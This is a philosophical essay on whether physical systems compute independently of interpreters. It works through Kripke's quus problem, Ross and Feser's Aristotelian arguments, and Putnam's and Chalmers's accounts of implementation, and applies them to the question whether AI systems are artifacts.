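The example also shows how Kripke's problem differs from Searle's, since Kripke's remains even after everyone has agreed on what the symbols stand for. Under the usual scheme for writing negative numbers in binary, the pattern for 200 stands for −56, and −56 + 100 is 44 by ordinary addition. That reading raises Searle's problem because it changes what the symbols stand for, as swapping the labels did with Block's gate.

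### Where else the function might come from

**Inspecting the wiring.** Several readers of Feser's post replied that inputs and outputs may be ambiguous but logic gates are not, so anyone who opened the machine could tell adding from quadding. The blog Somewhat Abnormal (2013) gives the most careful version of this reply, directed at Ross. It argues that if physics is deterministic, the complete physical facts about a machine settle every output it will ever give, every output it would have given to inputs that nobody entered, and even when a wire will burn out. Any uncertainty about what the machine would do then comes from incomplete knowledge of those facts.

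This is right about outputs. But the blogger accepts that a machine with such a wire would be executing something like quaddition all along. On that view no machine ever malfunctions, because even its breakdowns are part of the function it computes. A smashed calculator would be correctly computing a function whose output is a blank screen. In the 8-bit adder, an inspector would find eight stages, each passing a carry to the next, and a last carry that goes nowhere. Someone who wanted ordinary addition would say a part is missing there, while someone who wanted addition modulo 256 would consider the circuit complete. The wiring explains why the adder outputs 44, but it doesn't settle whether 44 is the correct output.

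How strong the reply is therefore depends on what "computes" means. The wiring settles which function a system computes if computing a function just means producing that function's outputs, but not if anything that computes must also be able to compute wrongly.

Stabler (1987), in *Kripke on functionalism and automata*, maintains that a small elaboration of the standard definition of computing avoids the circularity. On this definition, a system computes a function if physical laws guarantee that it gives the right outputs when it satisfies "conditions of normal operation" for long enough. The example is a wire that passes on however many voltage pulses it receives, and so seems to compute the identity function, which returns the number it is given. Ramos-Díaz (2026), in *A New Problem for Naturalizing Logico-Mathematical Knowledge?*, supposes that the wire cannot carry more than ten pulses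 and invents "quidentity", a function that returns numbers up to ten unchanged and gives 0 for anything larger. If the wire computes quidentity, it is working normally when it outputs nothing after receiving eleven pulses, and would be malfunctioning if it passed them all on. As Buechner had already objected, we have to know which function the wire computes before we can say what counts as normal, so Stabler's definition cannot be used to identify the function.

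An engineer could try to avoid this by defining normal conditions in purely physical terms, such as a range of temperatures and supply voltages. Ramos-Díaz answers that "normal" can mean either behaving as physical laws would lead one to expect or applying a rule correctly, and that these are different. The adder, for example, returns 44 at a normal temperature and voltage. It would return 300 with a ninth output line, but it would then be a different circuit. Only someone who already had ordinary addition in mind would think of the nine-line circuit as the same adder without its limitation.

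Kripke accepts that, for ordinary machines, the designer's intention settles which function the machine computes. Burgess thinks people overlook the problem because computers have designers, who meant them to carry out particular algorithms. The adder's designer can say that it is for addition modulo 256, and then 44 is correct. This supports premise 2, because it makes the function depend on a mind. It also fits Preston's view that a calculator computes because somebody once assigned digits to its voltages.

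Appealing to the designer's intentions also leaves questions open. Kripke's sceptic can ask whether the designer meant addition or quaddition. Users may disagree with designers, and *Does Kripke's Argument Against Functionalism Undermine the Standard View of What Computers Are?* (Buechner 2018) leaves open which user has the authority to stipulate what a machine computes. A trained network is a harder case still, since nobody chose its algorithm. For brains, the only available designer is God, and Feser rejects that option even though he believes in God. On that option, the meaning of a person's thoughts would lie in God's mind, not the person's own.

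According to Feser, Buechner disputes the suggestion that evolution gave brains their programs without a designer, because for any program natural selection might have put into an animal, another has equal survival value. An animal that quadded would do as well as one that added if it never had to deal with 57 of anything. Burgess goes further and denies that evolution gives anything a purpose. On this view, a Darwinian can say that hearts pump blood but not that pumping is their purpose.

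Buechner's point is the safer of the two. Natural selection may provide no basis for distinguishing adding from quadding but still provide one for distinguishing a working heart from a failing one. Biologists and doctors talk about heart failure without thinking of a designer, and it would be surprising if this were only a figure of speech. If natural selection can supply even a coarse standard of success and failure, some natural systems can malfunction without any interpreter.

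The remaining suggestion is that a brain has a purpose of its own, as a liana vine has the purpose of taking in water, and that this purpose settles which program the brain runs. Buechner has no sympathy for this suggestion. Feser does, but points out that it doesn't help materialists, because they hold that matter has no purposes. Aristotelians who do accept purposes in nature have to allow that some natural things might have definite functions without an interpreter. They would presumably deny this of the adder, since silicon has no purpose that concerns arithmetic, but their reason would be a view about silicon, not Kripke's argument.

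Burgess mentions another possible answer, from followers of the philosopher David Lewis, that doesn't depend on minds or purposes. Some distinctions may be built into reality. If addition is marked out by such a distinction and quaddition is not, a machine that comes close to computing both is adding. Burgess responds only with an "incredulous stare" and wonders what Kripke would say. Even if the idea rules out quaddition, it does little to settle which function the 8-bit adder computes, because addition modulo 256 is as respectable mathematically as ordinary addition.

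### Ross: the machine never adds

Ross (1992), in *Immaterial Aspects of Thought*, used the same material to reach a different conclusion. Ross taught philosophy at the University of Pennsylvania and worked in the tradition of Aristotle and Aquinas. In outline, he argued:

1. Some thinking has a definite form.
2. No physical process has a definite form.
3. So some thinking is not wholly a physical process.

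A thought has a definite form, in Ross's sense, if it realizes one abstract function and excludes every incompatible one. The inference "If it is raining, the street is wet; it is raining; so the street is wet" has the form logicians call *modus ponens*. This form is valid because it never leads from true premises to a false conclusion, whatever sentences one puts in. Ross argues that someone who reasons this way, even once, must be using a form that covers all the other cases too, including those too long for anyone to state. If the thought were indeterminate between this form and an invalid one, it would not be valid reasoning. Similarly, a person who adds 11 and 11 is using a function that would have given 44 for 22 and 22.

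A device can give the correct answer to every addition problem without adding. For example, it could fetch each answer in a sealed envelope and hand it over unopened. Ross compares the list of a function's inputs and outputs to the tail of a comet.

One could reject step 1 by claiming that people, too, only approximate adding. Ross thinks this would mean giving up far too much, because nobody would then ever have done any logic or pure mathematics. He also thinks the claim defeats itself, because denying that anyone really adds requires a definite thought of what adding is, which is the kind of thought in dispute. Feser (2013), in *Kripke, Ross, and the Immaterial Aspects of Thought*, adds that if the claim were true, no argument for it could be valid.

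For step 2, Ross relies on quus and similar examples. One is a function that matches addition for 10⁴⁰ years, longer than the universe is expected to last, and then gives answers that are too large by 1. Even infinitely many outputs would not exclude every rival function, since two functions can agree on all even numbers and differ on odd ones. To exclude them all, a machine would have to do everything it does and also everything it might have done instead. Ross maintains that describing the mechanism in more detail does not exclude them either.

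Ross concludes that "the machine never adds". In his view, it adds only by simulation, "the way puppets walk", and people call this adding because the machine reliably gets the same results they do.

### From "indeterminate" to "never"

Kripke's sceptic says there is no fact about whether a machine or a person adds or quadds. Ross thinks there is a fact in both cases, and that people really do add. He argues that the machine does neither, because realizing a function requires excluding the functions incompatible with it, and the machine does not exclude them.

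Ramos-Díaz sets out this step more formally. Suppose a machine follows a mathematical rule because of its physical properties alone. Those properties fit some incompatible rule equally well, so the machine follows that rule too. But nothing can follow two incompatible rules at the same time and in the same respect. Therefore no machine follows such a rule because of its physical properties alone. Ramos-Díaz imagines a visitor from a planet where people do "quathematics", who examines the ten-pulse wire and calls it an excellent quidentity device. The visitor and an engineer from Earth could agree on every physical fact and still disagree about which rule the wire follows.

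The argument's weak point is that the rival rules usually have something in common. Identity and quidentity agree about small numbers, and one could say that the wire computes just that common part. This is even more plausible for the 8-bit adder, because a table with 65,536 entries completely describes addition modulo 256, and the circuit can go through them all in a moment. Ross's remark that no machine can produce every output of a function is true of ordinary addition but not of this table. He could object that the same pair of numbers might give a different result tomorrow, but the wiring affects what will happen tomorrow, as Somewhat Abnormal insists. Ramos-Díaz notes that the argument does not strictly require an infinite function, only one with cases that would take longer than the life of the universe to reach, but the adder has no such cases.

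The move from "indeterminate" to "never" is persuasive for functions that no machine could compute in full, but weak for small finite ones. Kripke's point about malfunction is stronger because it does not depend on infinity. Even when people have the complete table of a machine's inputs and outputs, they can ask whether 44 is a correct output or a malfunction.

Searle holds that a pocket calculator does add, relative to the people who use it, whereas Ross holds that no interpretation could make it add, any more than regarding a puppet as a walker makes it walk. Ross adds in a footnote that addition applies to numbers, and machines process only signals that represent numbers. This would not trouble anyone who takes computation to be the manipulation of symbols. Ross therefore supports the first half of premise 2, that nothing physical computes in itself, but not the second half, that a machine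 computes relative to an interpreter. His view also conflicts with premise 1, because something that never computes cannot be an AI system by virtue of the computation it performs. A follower of Ross would have to define AI by the computation it *simulates*, and then show that simulating also depends on minds.

Ramos-Díaz's 2026 paper gives premise 2 better support. Its slogan, "If it realizes all, it realizes none", is close to Ross's view, but the paper concludes only that physical properties are not sufficient to settle which function a machine computes. A designer's intentions or a community's mathematical practices can help settle it, and the machine then computes in a mind-dependent sense. The argument does not require anything like Searle's wall. It allows that most objects compute nothing and that a given machine is a candidate for some rules and not others.

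### Objections to Ross, and Feser's defence

The main published criticism of Ross comes from the philosopher Peter Dillard, who pointed out in 2011 that there is a determinate difference between an AND gate and an OR gate. Feser answers with Kripke's point that only the designer's intentions settle whether a circuit is an AND gate or a faulty version of something else. He adds that a computer is an artifact, so its functional features come from outside it. This may be true, but it can't be used in the argument about AI, which is supposed to show that a machine is an artifact because its computation depends on minds. The argument would be circular if that dependence rested on the machine's being an artifact.

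Dillard also suspects that the indeterminacy is only a limit on what people can know. Feser replies that Kripke explicitly rules this out, since even an omniscient God could not find a fact that settles whether someone meant plus or quus. Feser adds that a geometry teacher who says there are no perfect circles in the material world is not confessing ignorance either. The comparison isn't quite right, because a magnifying glass reveals the flaws in a drawn circle, whereas a machine can match addition exactly everywhere it operates. The adder is a better example, since someone who knew all its outputs in advance still could not tell from them which were errors.

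Dillard's most interesting objection uses Ross's own Aristotelianism. Aristotelians believe that natural things have powers directed at particular effects, as a match is directed at producing flame and heat, and this seems to make some physical processes definite. Feser answers that forms in matter are always imperfect approximations, and that being directed at something does not make it definite in the way a concept is. In an example he borrows from Hilary Putnam, a state in a dog's brain may have evolved to help the dog get meat, but a vegetable product with the same look, smell and taste would satisfy the dog just as well, so there is no fact about whether the state represents meat in particular.

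If, as this reply holds, natural directedness is too coarse to fix what a dog's brain state represents, it is probably also too coarse to fix whether a brain adds or quadds. The appeal to purposes in nature would then fail for Aristotelians too, at least where no intellect is involved, and which function a natural thing computes would be as unsettled as it is for a machine.

Finally, Dillard suggests giving up step 1 and adopting the solution Kripke found in Wittgenstein. On this view, no fact makes it true that a person means addition, but the person's community may properly say so as long as the person's answers agree with everyone else's. Feser replies, following Searle, that this assumes people know what they mean by "agree". He prefers to treat meaning addition as a basic kind of state that behaviour or mental images cannot explain. Kripke had called this move desperate because it leaves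 the state mysterious, but Feser thinks a mystery is better than a contradiction. Dillard raised three further objections in *Ross revisited* (2014), and Feser responded in *Revisiting Ross on the immateriality of thought* (2017).

Robert Pasnau accused Aquinas of a "content fallacy", confusing what a thought is about with what the thought itself is like. A person can think about a red sports car without having a red thought. Some people have since raised the same objection to Ross, taking him to infer that thoughts are definite from the fact that they are about definite functions. Feser replies that Ross attributes definiteness to the thinking itself. Someone who reasons by *modus ponens* need not be thinking *about* *modus ponens*. Feser's reading seems fair, because Ross argues from what people do when they reason.

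Brian Leftow suggests that the brain and its physical environment might together settle what a thought is about, even if the brain alone does not. This bears directly on premise 2, because history might settle what a machine computes, much as it makes a mark in the sand a footprint. Feser answers that one can treat the brain and its surroundings as one large machine and ask Kripke's question again, since nothing in the larger machine would show whether its next output was a sum or a malfunction. But a calculator's surroundings include its designers. If their intentions are physical states, then the physical facts taken as a whole do settle what the calculator is for. To deny this, Feser has to rely on step 1 and the immateriality of thought. Premise 2 needs neither, because it requires only that surroundings *without* interpreters leave the computation open. The hardest case for it is natural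 selection.

Feser's last opponent is Paul Churchland, who in *Plato's Camera* (2012) describes the brain as forming maps of the world out of patterns of neural activity. Feser is willing to grant that it does, but he argues that nothing in the lines of a road map settles whether an inch stands for one mile or ten, and that a printed key would only add more marks that need interpreting. He also complains that Churchland has changed the subject by describing cognition without truth or logic. The road map argument is more relevant to machines, because engineers also speak of patterns of activity in artificial networks as representing things. Feser would presumably reply that nothing in those patterns settles what they represent.

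### Falling bodies and benzene rings

Step 2 of Ross's argument applies to everything physical, and Ross accepts this. A body falling in a vacuum near the ground drops about 16*t*² feet in *t* seconds, which is 16 feet after one second and 64 after two. Ross holds that the body fits some incompatible function equally well, one that differs from 16*t*² only in cases that never actually occur. His point is not that air or the pull of other bodies makes real falls inexact, since the rival function is an idealization too. He also does not deny that there are laws of nature. Falling is regular enough for mathematics to describe it, but that regularity does not determine a single function.

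A falling stone is natural, so if its fall is as indeterminate as a calculator's sums, formal indeterminacy cannot be what makes the calculator an artifact. Ramos-Díaz states that the argument applies to organic systems as much as to artificial ones. The physicist who idealizes a natural process gives it a definite function from outside, while the process itself has structures and powers that the mathematics approximates.

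Ross makes an exception for "definite natural structures" such as benzene rings and carbon crystals. He says that these structures are real and occur in many things, because their descriptions include the kind of matter involved. A benzene ring, for example, consists of six carbon atoms joined in a ring, with a hydrogen atom attached to each, so it is not a pure function. Once someone abstracts the form from the matter, a molecule or a gene fits incompatible structures as readily as an adding machine does.

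Ross's exception separates two kinds of description. Some descriptions name the material, and others are medium-independent, meaning that they specify only differences between states and would apply equally to silicon or brass gears. Both kinds apply to chips as well as trees, so the exception does not separate natural things, such as benzene, from artifacts, such as calculators. A chip has a definite structure if one describes it with its matter included, as silicon with certain impurities in certain places and metal connections between them. In a footnote, Ross also groups structural steel, which is manufactured, with proteins and human beings, though Feser might count steel as natural, as he does plastic.

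Indeterminacy can distinguish the AI system from the stone only if we accept premise 1. Satisfying 16*t*² is not what makes something a stone, so a stone remains a stone even if no fact selects that function. According to premise 1, an AI system is an AI system because of the computation it performs, which is medium-independent. Indeterminacy therefore makes the AI's kind depend on an interpreter but leaves the stone's kind unaffected. But the same reasoning would apply to anything that people classify by a function. If neuroscientists classified a group of cells in a fish as an adder, the cells would be an adder only relative to an interpreter, yet nobody would conclude that they were an artifact.

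## Feser: computation, form and purpose

An Aristotelian can say more about the cells in the fish, because a fish has ends of its own and its cells serve them. Feser develops this idea in *From Aristotle to John Searle and Back Again*, where he first defends Searle's argument and then explains how an Aristotelian can avoid its conclusion.

Feser begins with the Scholastics, the Aristotelians of the medieval universities, who explained a thing by its matter, its form, what brought it about and the end towards which it tends. According to Feser, Galileo, Descartes, Boyle and Newton removed form and end from the study of nature and thought of natural things as machines. On this "mechanical" view, a vine, like a clock, has no ends except those that somebody has for it.

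Scientists nevertheless write of programs in the genome and algorithms in the brain, and some physicists treat the universe itself as a computer. Searle's argument threatens these descriptions. Feser reasons that if computation is a human artifact, a biologist is no more justified in explaining a cell by computation than by the concept of a chair.

Feser's abstract infers artifact status from observer-relativity, as the argument about AI does. But Stablecross's *Notes on Feser's "From Aristotle..."*, a critical blog commentary, quotes a sentence from the paper with the reverse inference, that a thing's status as a computer would be observer-relative because a computer is a sort of artifact. The order hardly matters for Feser's purpose, since either way scientists would no longer be entitled to computational explanations. It matters for AI because the reversed order would make the argument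 circular, as Feser's answer to Dillard did.

Feser answers several possible replies to Searle. He argues that even if someone found exact empirical criteria for being a computer, counting whatever meets them as a computer would still be a convention. The right physical structure is necessary for a given computation, but not sufficient. Evolution could produce something symbol-like without producing symbols, just as anything chair-like it produced would not be a chair.

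This last answer works only if evolved things have no purposes. An organ that evolved and does what an eye does is an eye, not just something eye-like, and symbols may resemble eyes more than chairs. Feser can insist that symbols are like chairs on the mechanical view, which allows no natural purposes, but he goes on to reject that view.

### Real patterns and natural purposes

Feser thinks Searle's critics have failed to refute him, but that to establish his own view, Searle must also show there is no good positive case for computation in nature. Feser believes there is one, because computational descriptions track what Daniel Dennett calls "real patterns", regularities that let people predict what they could never work out particle by particle. For example, a biologist who knows the genetic code can predict which protein a stretch of DNA will yield.

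So computation seems to be both absent from nature and present in it. Feser resolves this by arguing that computational notions are formal and final causes under new names. The distinction between software and hardware resembles that between form and matter, since a program, like a form, is a pattern that material can take on. Algorithms also involve ends. Feser cites the biologist John Mayfield's remark that an algorithm must have an outcome and that its instructions are "goal-oriented".

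Feser also mentions the distinction between bugs and features, which best shows why ends are relevant. In sickle-cell disease, a change of one letter in a gene alters one amino acid in haemoglobin, and the red blood cells become stiff and curved. The altered gene obeys the laws of chemistry just as the usual one does, so to call the change an error in the genetic program, a biologist has to assume that the gene is *for* something. With an office computer, the programmer's purposes determine what counts as an error. Feser points out that no such purposes are available in nature, so either the talk of errors is a convenient fiction or the organism has ends of its own. He takes the second option.

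Feser (2017), in *Science, computers, and Aristotle*, sums up the paper by telling anyone who believes that the brain or the genome is a computer that "you are really an Aristotelian whether you realize it or not". One can set out the reasoning like this:

1. If natural things have no forms or ends of their own, nothing in nature computes in itself.
2. Some natural things do compute in themselves.

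Therefore natural things have forms and ends of their own.

Searle would deny step 2, just as he denied that a brain whose pattern matched a text editor's would be running the editor. Real patterns are therefore not enough to establish the step. The talk of errors is better evidence, because a mere pattern cannot go wrong, and it makes a fair case that living things have ends. It gives little support to the idea that the universe is a computer, since it is hard to imagine what would count as the universe malfunctioning.

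Feser's own defence of Ross also limits what natural ends can settle. If an organism's ends are too coarse to settle whether a dog's brain state is about meat, they might also be too coarse to settle which of several similar mathematical functions a group of neurons computes, even if they settle that a gene is for making haemoglobin. Even the sickle-cell gene is a less clear case than it seems, because people who carry a single copy have some protection against malaria.

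### What becomes of premise 2

Feser grants premise 2 of the argument about AI, that nothing physical performs a computation in itself, only on the assumption that nature is mechanical. He thinks that assumption is false, so he cannot assert the premise without qualification, although people who read only his defence of Searle might think he does.

Feser keeps to the same position in *Aristotle's Revenge* (2019). In one section he asks whether computation is intrinsic to physics, meaning whether it exists apart from human convention and any observer, even when nobody has interpreted the symbols. According to the publisher's table of contents, the section covers the computational paradigm, Searle's critique and then Aristotle, much as the 2016 paper does. The philosopher Monte Johnson, who reviewed the book, reads Feser's answer as yes.

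Feser could accept a narrower premise, that a thing with no relevant ends of its own computes only relative to an interpreter. This would presumably cover chips, because silicon and copper have no tendency of their own to do arithmetic. But anyone who applies the premise to a chip must already know that it lacks such ends, which is most of what an Aristotelian means by calling it an artifact, so Searle's argument adds little. Appealing to real patterns doesn't distinguish chips from organisms either, since a chip matches its program at least as closely as a genome matches any program that biologists attribute to it. They differ in whose ends the pattern serves. An Aristotelian who wants to show that an AI is an artifact would therefore do better to start from its form and ends, as Feser does.

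### Three kinds of thing and three kinds of meaning

In 2023, Feser drew a parallel between Aristotle's classification of physical things and Searle's classification of intentionality, which is the way a thought or sentence is *about* something. Directedness connects the two classifications. A vine is directed towards taking in water and a thought towards its object, although only the thought's directedness is mental.

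| Kind of thing | Kind of intentionality | Directedness |
|---|---|---|
| Natural substance, such as a liana vine | Intrinsic, such as the thought that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris | Built in |
| Artifact, such as a hammock | Derived, such as the written sentence "The Eiffel Tower is in Paris" | Borrowed from a mind |
| Aggregate, such as a heap of dead vines | As-if, such as dark clouds that "mean" rain | Only apparent |

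Without the conventions of English, the letters of the sentence would mean no more than "gjaargrvma". They get their meaning from the thoughts people use them to express. A thought's meaning is "intrinsic" in the sense that it isn't borrowed from anything else. The clouds have neither kind of meaning. People know that dark clouds and rain go together, so they infer one from the other.

Feser finds the same connection, in reverse, in Dennett's work. Dennett holds that if the physical facts are all the facts, then nothing settles what a thought means or whether the heart's function is to pump blood. Feser agrees that there are facts about meaning if and only if there are facts about function. He thinks that denying either kind of fact is incoherent, and concludes that the physical facts, as Dennett conceives them, are not all the facts.

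The parallel does not justify inferring a thing's place in one classification from its place in the other. If two farmers agree that an old oak marks the boundary between their fields, the oak acquires a derived meaning but remains a natural substance. So even if everything in an AI has only derived meaning, it does not follow that the AI is an artifact.

The parts of a trained network also may not all belong in the middle row. English speakers give a chatbot's words their meaning, but nobody assigned a meaning to the numbers in the network's inner layers. If some of those numbers vary with the language of the input, they seem more like the clouds than the sentence in Feser's scheme.

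### Why a computer is an artifact

Feser gives three grounds for classing computers as artifacts: their forms are merely accidental, their ends come from outside, and their powers reduce to those of their parts. Having ends from outside isn't enough to make something an artifact, since dog breeders also choose ends for the animals they produce. Whether a computer's form is accidental depends on whether its powers are reducible, because Feser's test for a substantial form is irreducible powers. His argument therefore depends mostly on reducibility.

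Feser holds that water passes this test, which is understandable because hydrogen burns and oxygen feeds a fire, but water puts fires out. Nothing similar happens in a chip, where the copper conducts as it would in any other wire. The chip's power to add consists of what its switches do as the manufacturer arranged them, together with people's practice of reading certain voltages as numbers.

The arrangement of the parts has to count as part of what the power reduces to. Otherwise a hammock would pass the test, since loose vines don't hold anybody up. But if arrangement counts, a trained network fails as well. Its reply follows from a very long series of multiplications and additions, which a person with enough paper and time could carry out by hand. Engineers may be unable to predict the reply or explain it in simpler terms, but that is a limit on their knowledge, not an additional power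 in the machine.

Many biologists would say that a vine's powers also reduce to those of its cells and molecules in their arrangement. Feser disagrees, but even if they are right, his conclusion that a computer has an accidental form still holds. In 2014, he remarked that if atomism were true, only the fundamental particles would have substantial forms and everything else would have accidental ones. His contrast between computers and living things would be weaker, however. A computer would still differ from a vine in having a use that people gave it, but both would be arrangements of more basic things.

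### Where a thing came from and what it is

For Feser, whether human beings made a thing is "a secondary issue". Some man-made things are natural, such as water made in a laboratory, and some things that nobody made have only an accidental form, such as a pile of stones at the bottom of a hill.

Feser (2015), in *Aristotle watches Blade Runner*, applies the principle to artificial people. The film's "replicants" are manufactured workers who look so human that a detective needs a psychological test to identify them. If replicants are robots, Feser argues, they belong with clocks and toaster ovens and no more have rationality than a statue of a man has eyes. Their apparent rationality would be observer-relative, a projection of the people who programmed them. But replicants consist at least partly of biological material and seem to have the unity of an organism. If they have substantial forms,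 Feser thinks they could well be genuinely rational despite being manufactured, and they would then be human beings "with very exotic origins".

Training is part of a network's origin, so Feser cannot rule out a natural AI merely because engineers started the training, and nobody can refute him merely by pointing out that no engineer wrote the resulting algorithm. His test is whether the network has a new substantial form, with powers that the materials and their arrangement do not explain. Training changes the charges in memory cells, but the cells still store charge as before, and the result can be overwritten with unrelated data. By Feser's test, training seems only to rearrange the materials, as retying the vines would, even billions of times.

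The test allows that some other way of making an AI could produce a substance. For example, an engineer might do so by growing a new kind of organism. The organism would be natural because of its living body, and it would not need to run any program.

### What Feser says about recent AI

Feser's writing on present-day AI is mostly about whether it thinks. In *No, AI does not have human-level intelligence*, Feser (2026) answers four academics who had argued in *Nature* that it does, and he refers readers to chapter 9 of his book *Immortal Souls* (2024) for a fuller treatment. He maintains that machine learning only simulates intelligence, just as older kinds of AI did. He compares a computer's methods to a stage magician's, which could not produce real magic even if magic existed. He thinks a computer's methods likewise cannot produce understanding, and that better data would only make the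 simulation more convincing.

His reason is that all AI algorithms are sensitive to the "syntax" of representations and not to their meaning. He explains this as sensitivity to their physical properties, but Searle's later argument rules out equating syntax with physical properties. The post makes much the same point as the Chinese Room, and neither supports premise 2.

Feser also writes that mimicry is all that computer architectures "are designed to do". This is hard to reconcile with his treatment of replicants, because the designers' aim is a fact about the machine's origin. A chemist who set out to make a convincing imitation of water might end up making water. The claim about methods is more relevant, since it concerns how the machine works, regardless of what its designers intended.

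Feser came closer to premise 2 in a 2019 post, which Mind Matters (2019) quotes. He wrote that, apart from its designers' intentions, a computer built from Tinkertoys, a wooden construction set, is only a bunch of sticks moving around. The currents in an electronic computer, he argued, have no more meaning in themselves than those in a toaster. On this view a computer's meaning depends on minds, but Feser still classifies computers as artifacts because of the account of form.

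### Gaine: natural things as God's artifacts

Feser ends the 2016 paper by arguing that natural objects are not a kind of artifact, because they have forms and ends of their own, and that God therefore does not relate to them as a craftsman does to his products. He rejects the approach of William Paley, who compared living things to watches and inferred that they had a designer.

Simon Francis Gaine, a Dominican theologian at Oxford, objects that Aquinas himself used this comparison. In *God is an Artificer*, Gaine quotes Aquinas's statement that natural things are "in a certain way the artefacts of God himself". The comparison is an analogy, since a human craftsman gives existing material an accidental form, whereas God creates the whole thing from nothing and gives it a substantial form and ends of its own. A tree can therefore be God's artifact and still have a substantial form, which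 a watch lacks. *Nova et Vetera*, a theological journal, printed the reply straight after Feser's paper.

Feser and Gaine may not be far apart, since both deny that a tree's ends are external to it. But Gaine's reply exposes a problem in premise 3, according to which a thing is an artifact if it is the kind of thing it is only through minds outside it. On Aquinas's view, a tree is what it is only because God conceived and made it, so premise 3 implies that the tree is an artifact in the same sense as a bed. A theist who wants to keep the contrast has to add that a thing is an artifact only if a mind gives its material an end that the material does not have as its own.

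Gaine thinks that a created craftsman cannot give something substantial form. This need not contradict what Feser says about laboratory water, because a chemist only brings hydrogen and oxygen together, and their natural powers produce the water. If engineers made an AI that was natural in Aristotle's sense, they would presumably have to do it indirectly too, by setting natural powers to work rather than imposing a pattern on materials that have no natural tendency toward it.

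### Johnson: what counts as mechanism?

Feser argues that his opponents must choose between a mechanical conception of nature, which leaves them no answer to Searle, and an Aristotelian one. In a review of *Aristotle's Revenge*, Johnson complains that Feser defines the mechanical picture only negatively, as the denial of the Aristotelian doctrines, and does not attribute it to anyone in particular. Feser admits that the early modern philosophers he associates with it did find purposes in human beings and in God. Aristotle himself praised the atomist Democritus, and either Aristotle or an early follower wrote the oldest surviving textbook on mechanics, which influenced Descartes.

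Johnson's interest is mainly historical, but the complaint also affects Feser's argument. If "mechanical" only means "without forms or ends", then Feser has shown at most that Searle's argument can't be answered unless nature contains forms or ends. A philosopher could agree with this and look for the ends in natural selection. Stablecross also calls the choice a false dilemma, though the blog's only alternative is to understand the mechanistic picture more deeply.

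Feser argues in the book that natural selection is itself teleological, and that a philosopher who appeals to it is therefore already relying on Aristotle. But this makes it very easy to count as an Aristotelian. Somebody can believe that hearts are for pumping, and even that some neural circuits are for adding, without believing in substantial forms. Feser's reasons for calling a computer an artifact depend on substantial forms, so a philosopher who accepts only natural functions has not yet accepted those reasons.

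## Objective limits on which computations a system performs

A philosopher who thinks calculators compute independently of any observer has to explain computing without mentioning anyone who interprets them. The least demanding explanation is the simple mapping account, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computation in Physical Systems* (2010) traces to Hilary Putnam. On this account, a physical system performs a computation if one can map its physical states onto the computation's states so that the two sequences match step by step. The mapping may group many physical states together, as engineers do when they count a range of voltages as a 1. The account doesn't limit this grouping, and in 1988 Putnam used that freedom to argue that an ordinary rock performs every computation of a certain kind.

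### A rock as a warning lamp

Putnam's theorem is about finite automata, which are abstract machines with a limited number of states and a rule that fixes which state comes next. For example, an automaton for a warning lamp might have three states: Off, Red and Green. It goes from Off to Red, then alternates between Red and Green.

Now take a rock between 12:00 and 12:06. Putnam assumed that an ordinary object is never in exactly the same total physical state twice, because light and gravity from changing things around it keep affecting it. The states that the rock passes through in any one minute therefore all differ from those of every other minute. One can call the six sets of states *r*1 to *r*6 and pair them with the states of the lamp:

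| Minute starting at | State of the rock | State of the automaton |
|---|---|---|
| 12:00 | *r*1 | Off |
| 12:01 | *r*2 | Red |
| 12:02 | *r*3 | Green |
| 12:03 | *r*4 | Red |
| 12:04 | *r*5 | Green |
| 12:05 | *r*6 | Red |

"Red" now means "*r*2 or *r*4 or *r*6", and "Green" means "*r*3 or *r*5". Under this mapping, the rock goes through the same sequence as the lamp. The method works for any automaton that takes no input, because one can always write out the automaton's run and pair each step with a successive interval in the rock's history. Putnam's example was an automaton that alternated between two states for seven minutes.

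The philosopher David Chalmers (1996), in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, sees no objective distinction between natural and unnatural states that would rule out "*r*2 or *r*4 or *r*6" as a genuine physical state, so he does not object to it on that ground.

### The transitions that did not occur

Chalmers objects instead that the table covers only one run, while an implementation must also behave correctly in circumstances that didn't arise. If someone had moved the rock into the shade at 12:02, it might have gone into a state that isn't in the table, whereas a working lamp would still go from Red to Green. The table may also omit some of the automaton's states. If the run had started at Red, it would never have reached Off, and the mapping would assign nothing to Off. A real lamp's circuit determines what it would do from Off, even on a day when nobody switches it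 off. Chalmers therefore requires that for *every* transition in the automaton's rule, the system would make the corresponding transition if it were in the corresponding state.

This requirement excludes the rock, but Chalmers shows that it excludes little else. Suppose the rock contains a clock, meaning any part that reliably goes through a long series of different states, and a dial, meaning any part that stays in whichever state someone puts it. One can pair the clock's readings with the automaton's run while the dial is at 1, and use the other dial settings for states that the run never reaches. All the required "would" statements are then true. Most physical systems contain parts that can serve as a clock and a dial, since even a scratch on a rock can be the dial.

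Chalmers attributes this result to the automata, which take no input and so do little more than follow a fixed sequence of states. Adding inputs helps, because the system must then respond differently to different inputs, but an odd case remains. Suppose one machine outputs 0 whatever number it receives, and another works out whether the number is prime and then outputs 0 either way. By the same sort of trick, a device that does only what the first machine does also implements the second, provided that it has a dial and keeps a record of its inputs, even though nothing in it tests for primes.

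Chalmers's solution is to use automata whose states have parts. A three-digit binary counter is a small example. At each step the rightmost digit flips, and each of the others flips if all the digits to its right are 1. To implement the counter, a system needs three separate regions, one for each digit, and these have to affect one another as the rule describes. If someone changed the middle digit, the system would have to continue counting from the new number, which a rock with a clock and a dial can't do.

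Some contrived systems could still satisfy the definition. Each part of such a system would have to record the states of all the parts at every earlier step, so a system with three parts would triple in size at each step and reach about 5 × 10⁴⁷ times its original size after 100 steps. No such system could exist for long, but Chalmers thinks a good definition should exclude it anyway, and he leaves the missing condition as an open problem. He also suspects that his requirement of separate regions is too strict, since computers with virtual memory move the same item from place to place.

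By this standard, Searle's wall is almost certainly not running WordStar. Chalmers grants only a "weak sense" in which computational descriptions are observer-relative. Most systems implement several automata, and observers can choose which one to talk about, but whether the system implements that automaton is an objective question.

In *Counterfactuals cannot count*, Bishop (2002) answers Chalmers with a weaker version of Putnam's theorem, according to which every open system implements, over a limited time, the *trace* of an automaton's run (the sequence of states the automaton goes through). Chalmers can accept this, because he already distinguishes a trace from an implementation. A film of the lamp shows the right colours in the right order, but it would keep showing them if somebody cut the lamp's wires.

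Schweizer (2019), in *Computation in Physical Systems*, rejects the demand for causal structure altogether. His main example is Turing's original computer, a person who follows instructions with pencil and paper. Schweizer writes out, line by line, a run of a small program that turns a row of two 1s into a row of three. He argues that no line causes the next, yet anyone can see that the sequence is a correct run of the program. He concludes that computation is a kind defined by convention, and that people describe machines in computational terms because it helps them predict what the machines will do.

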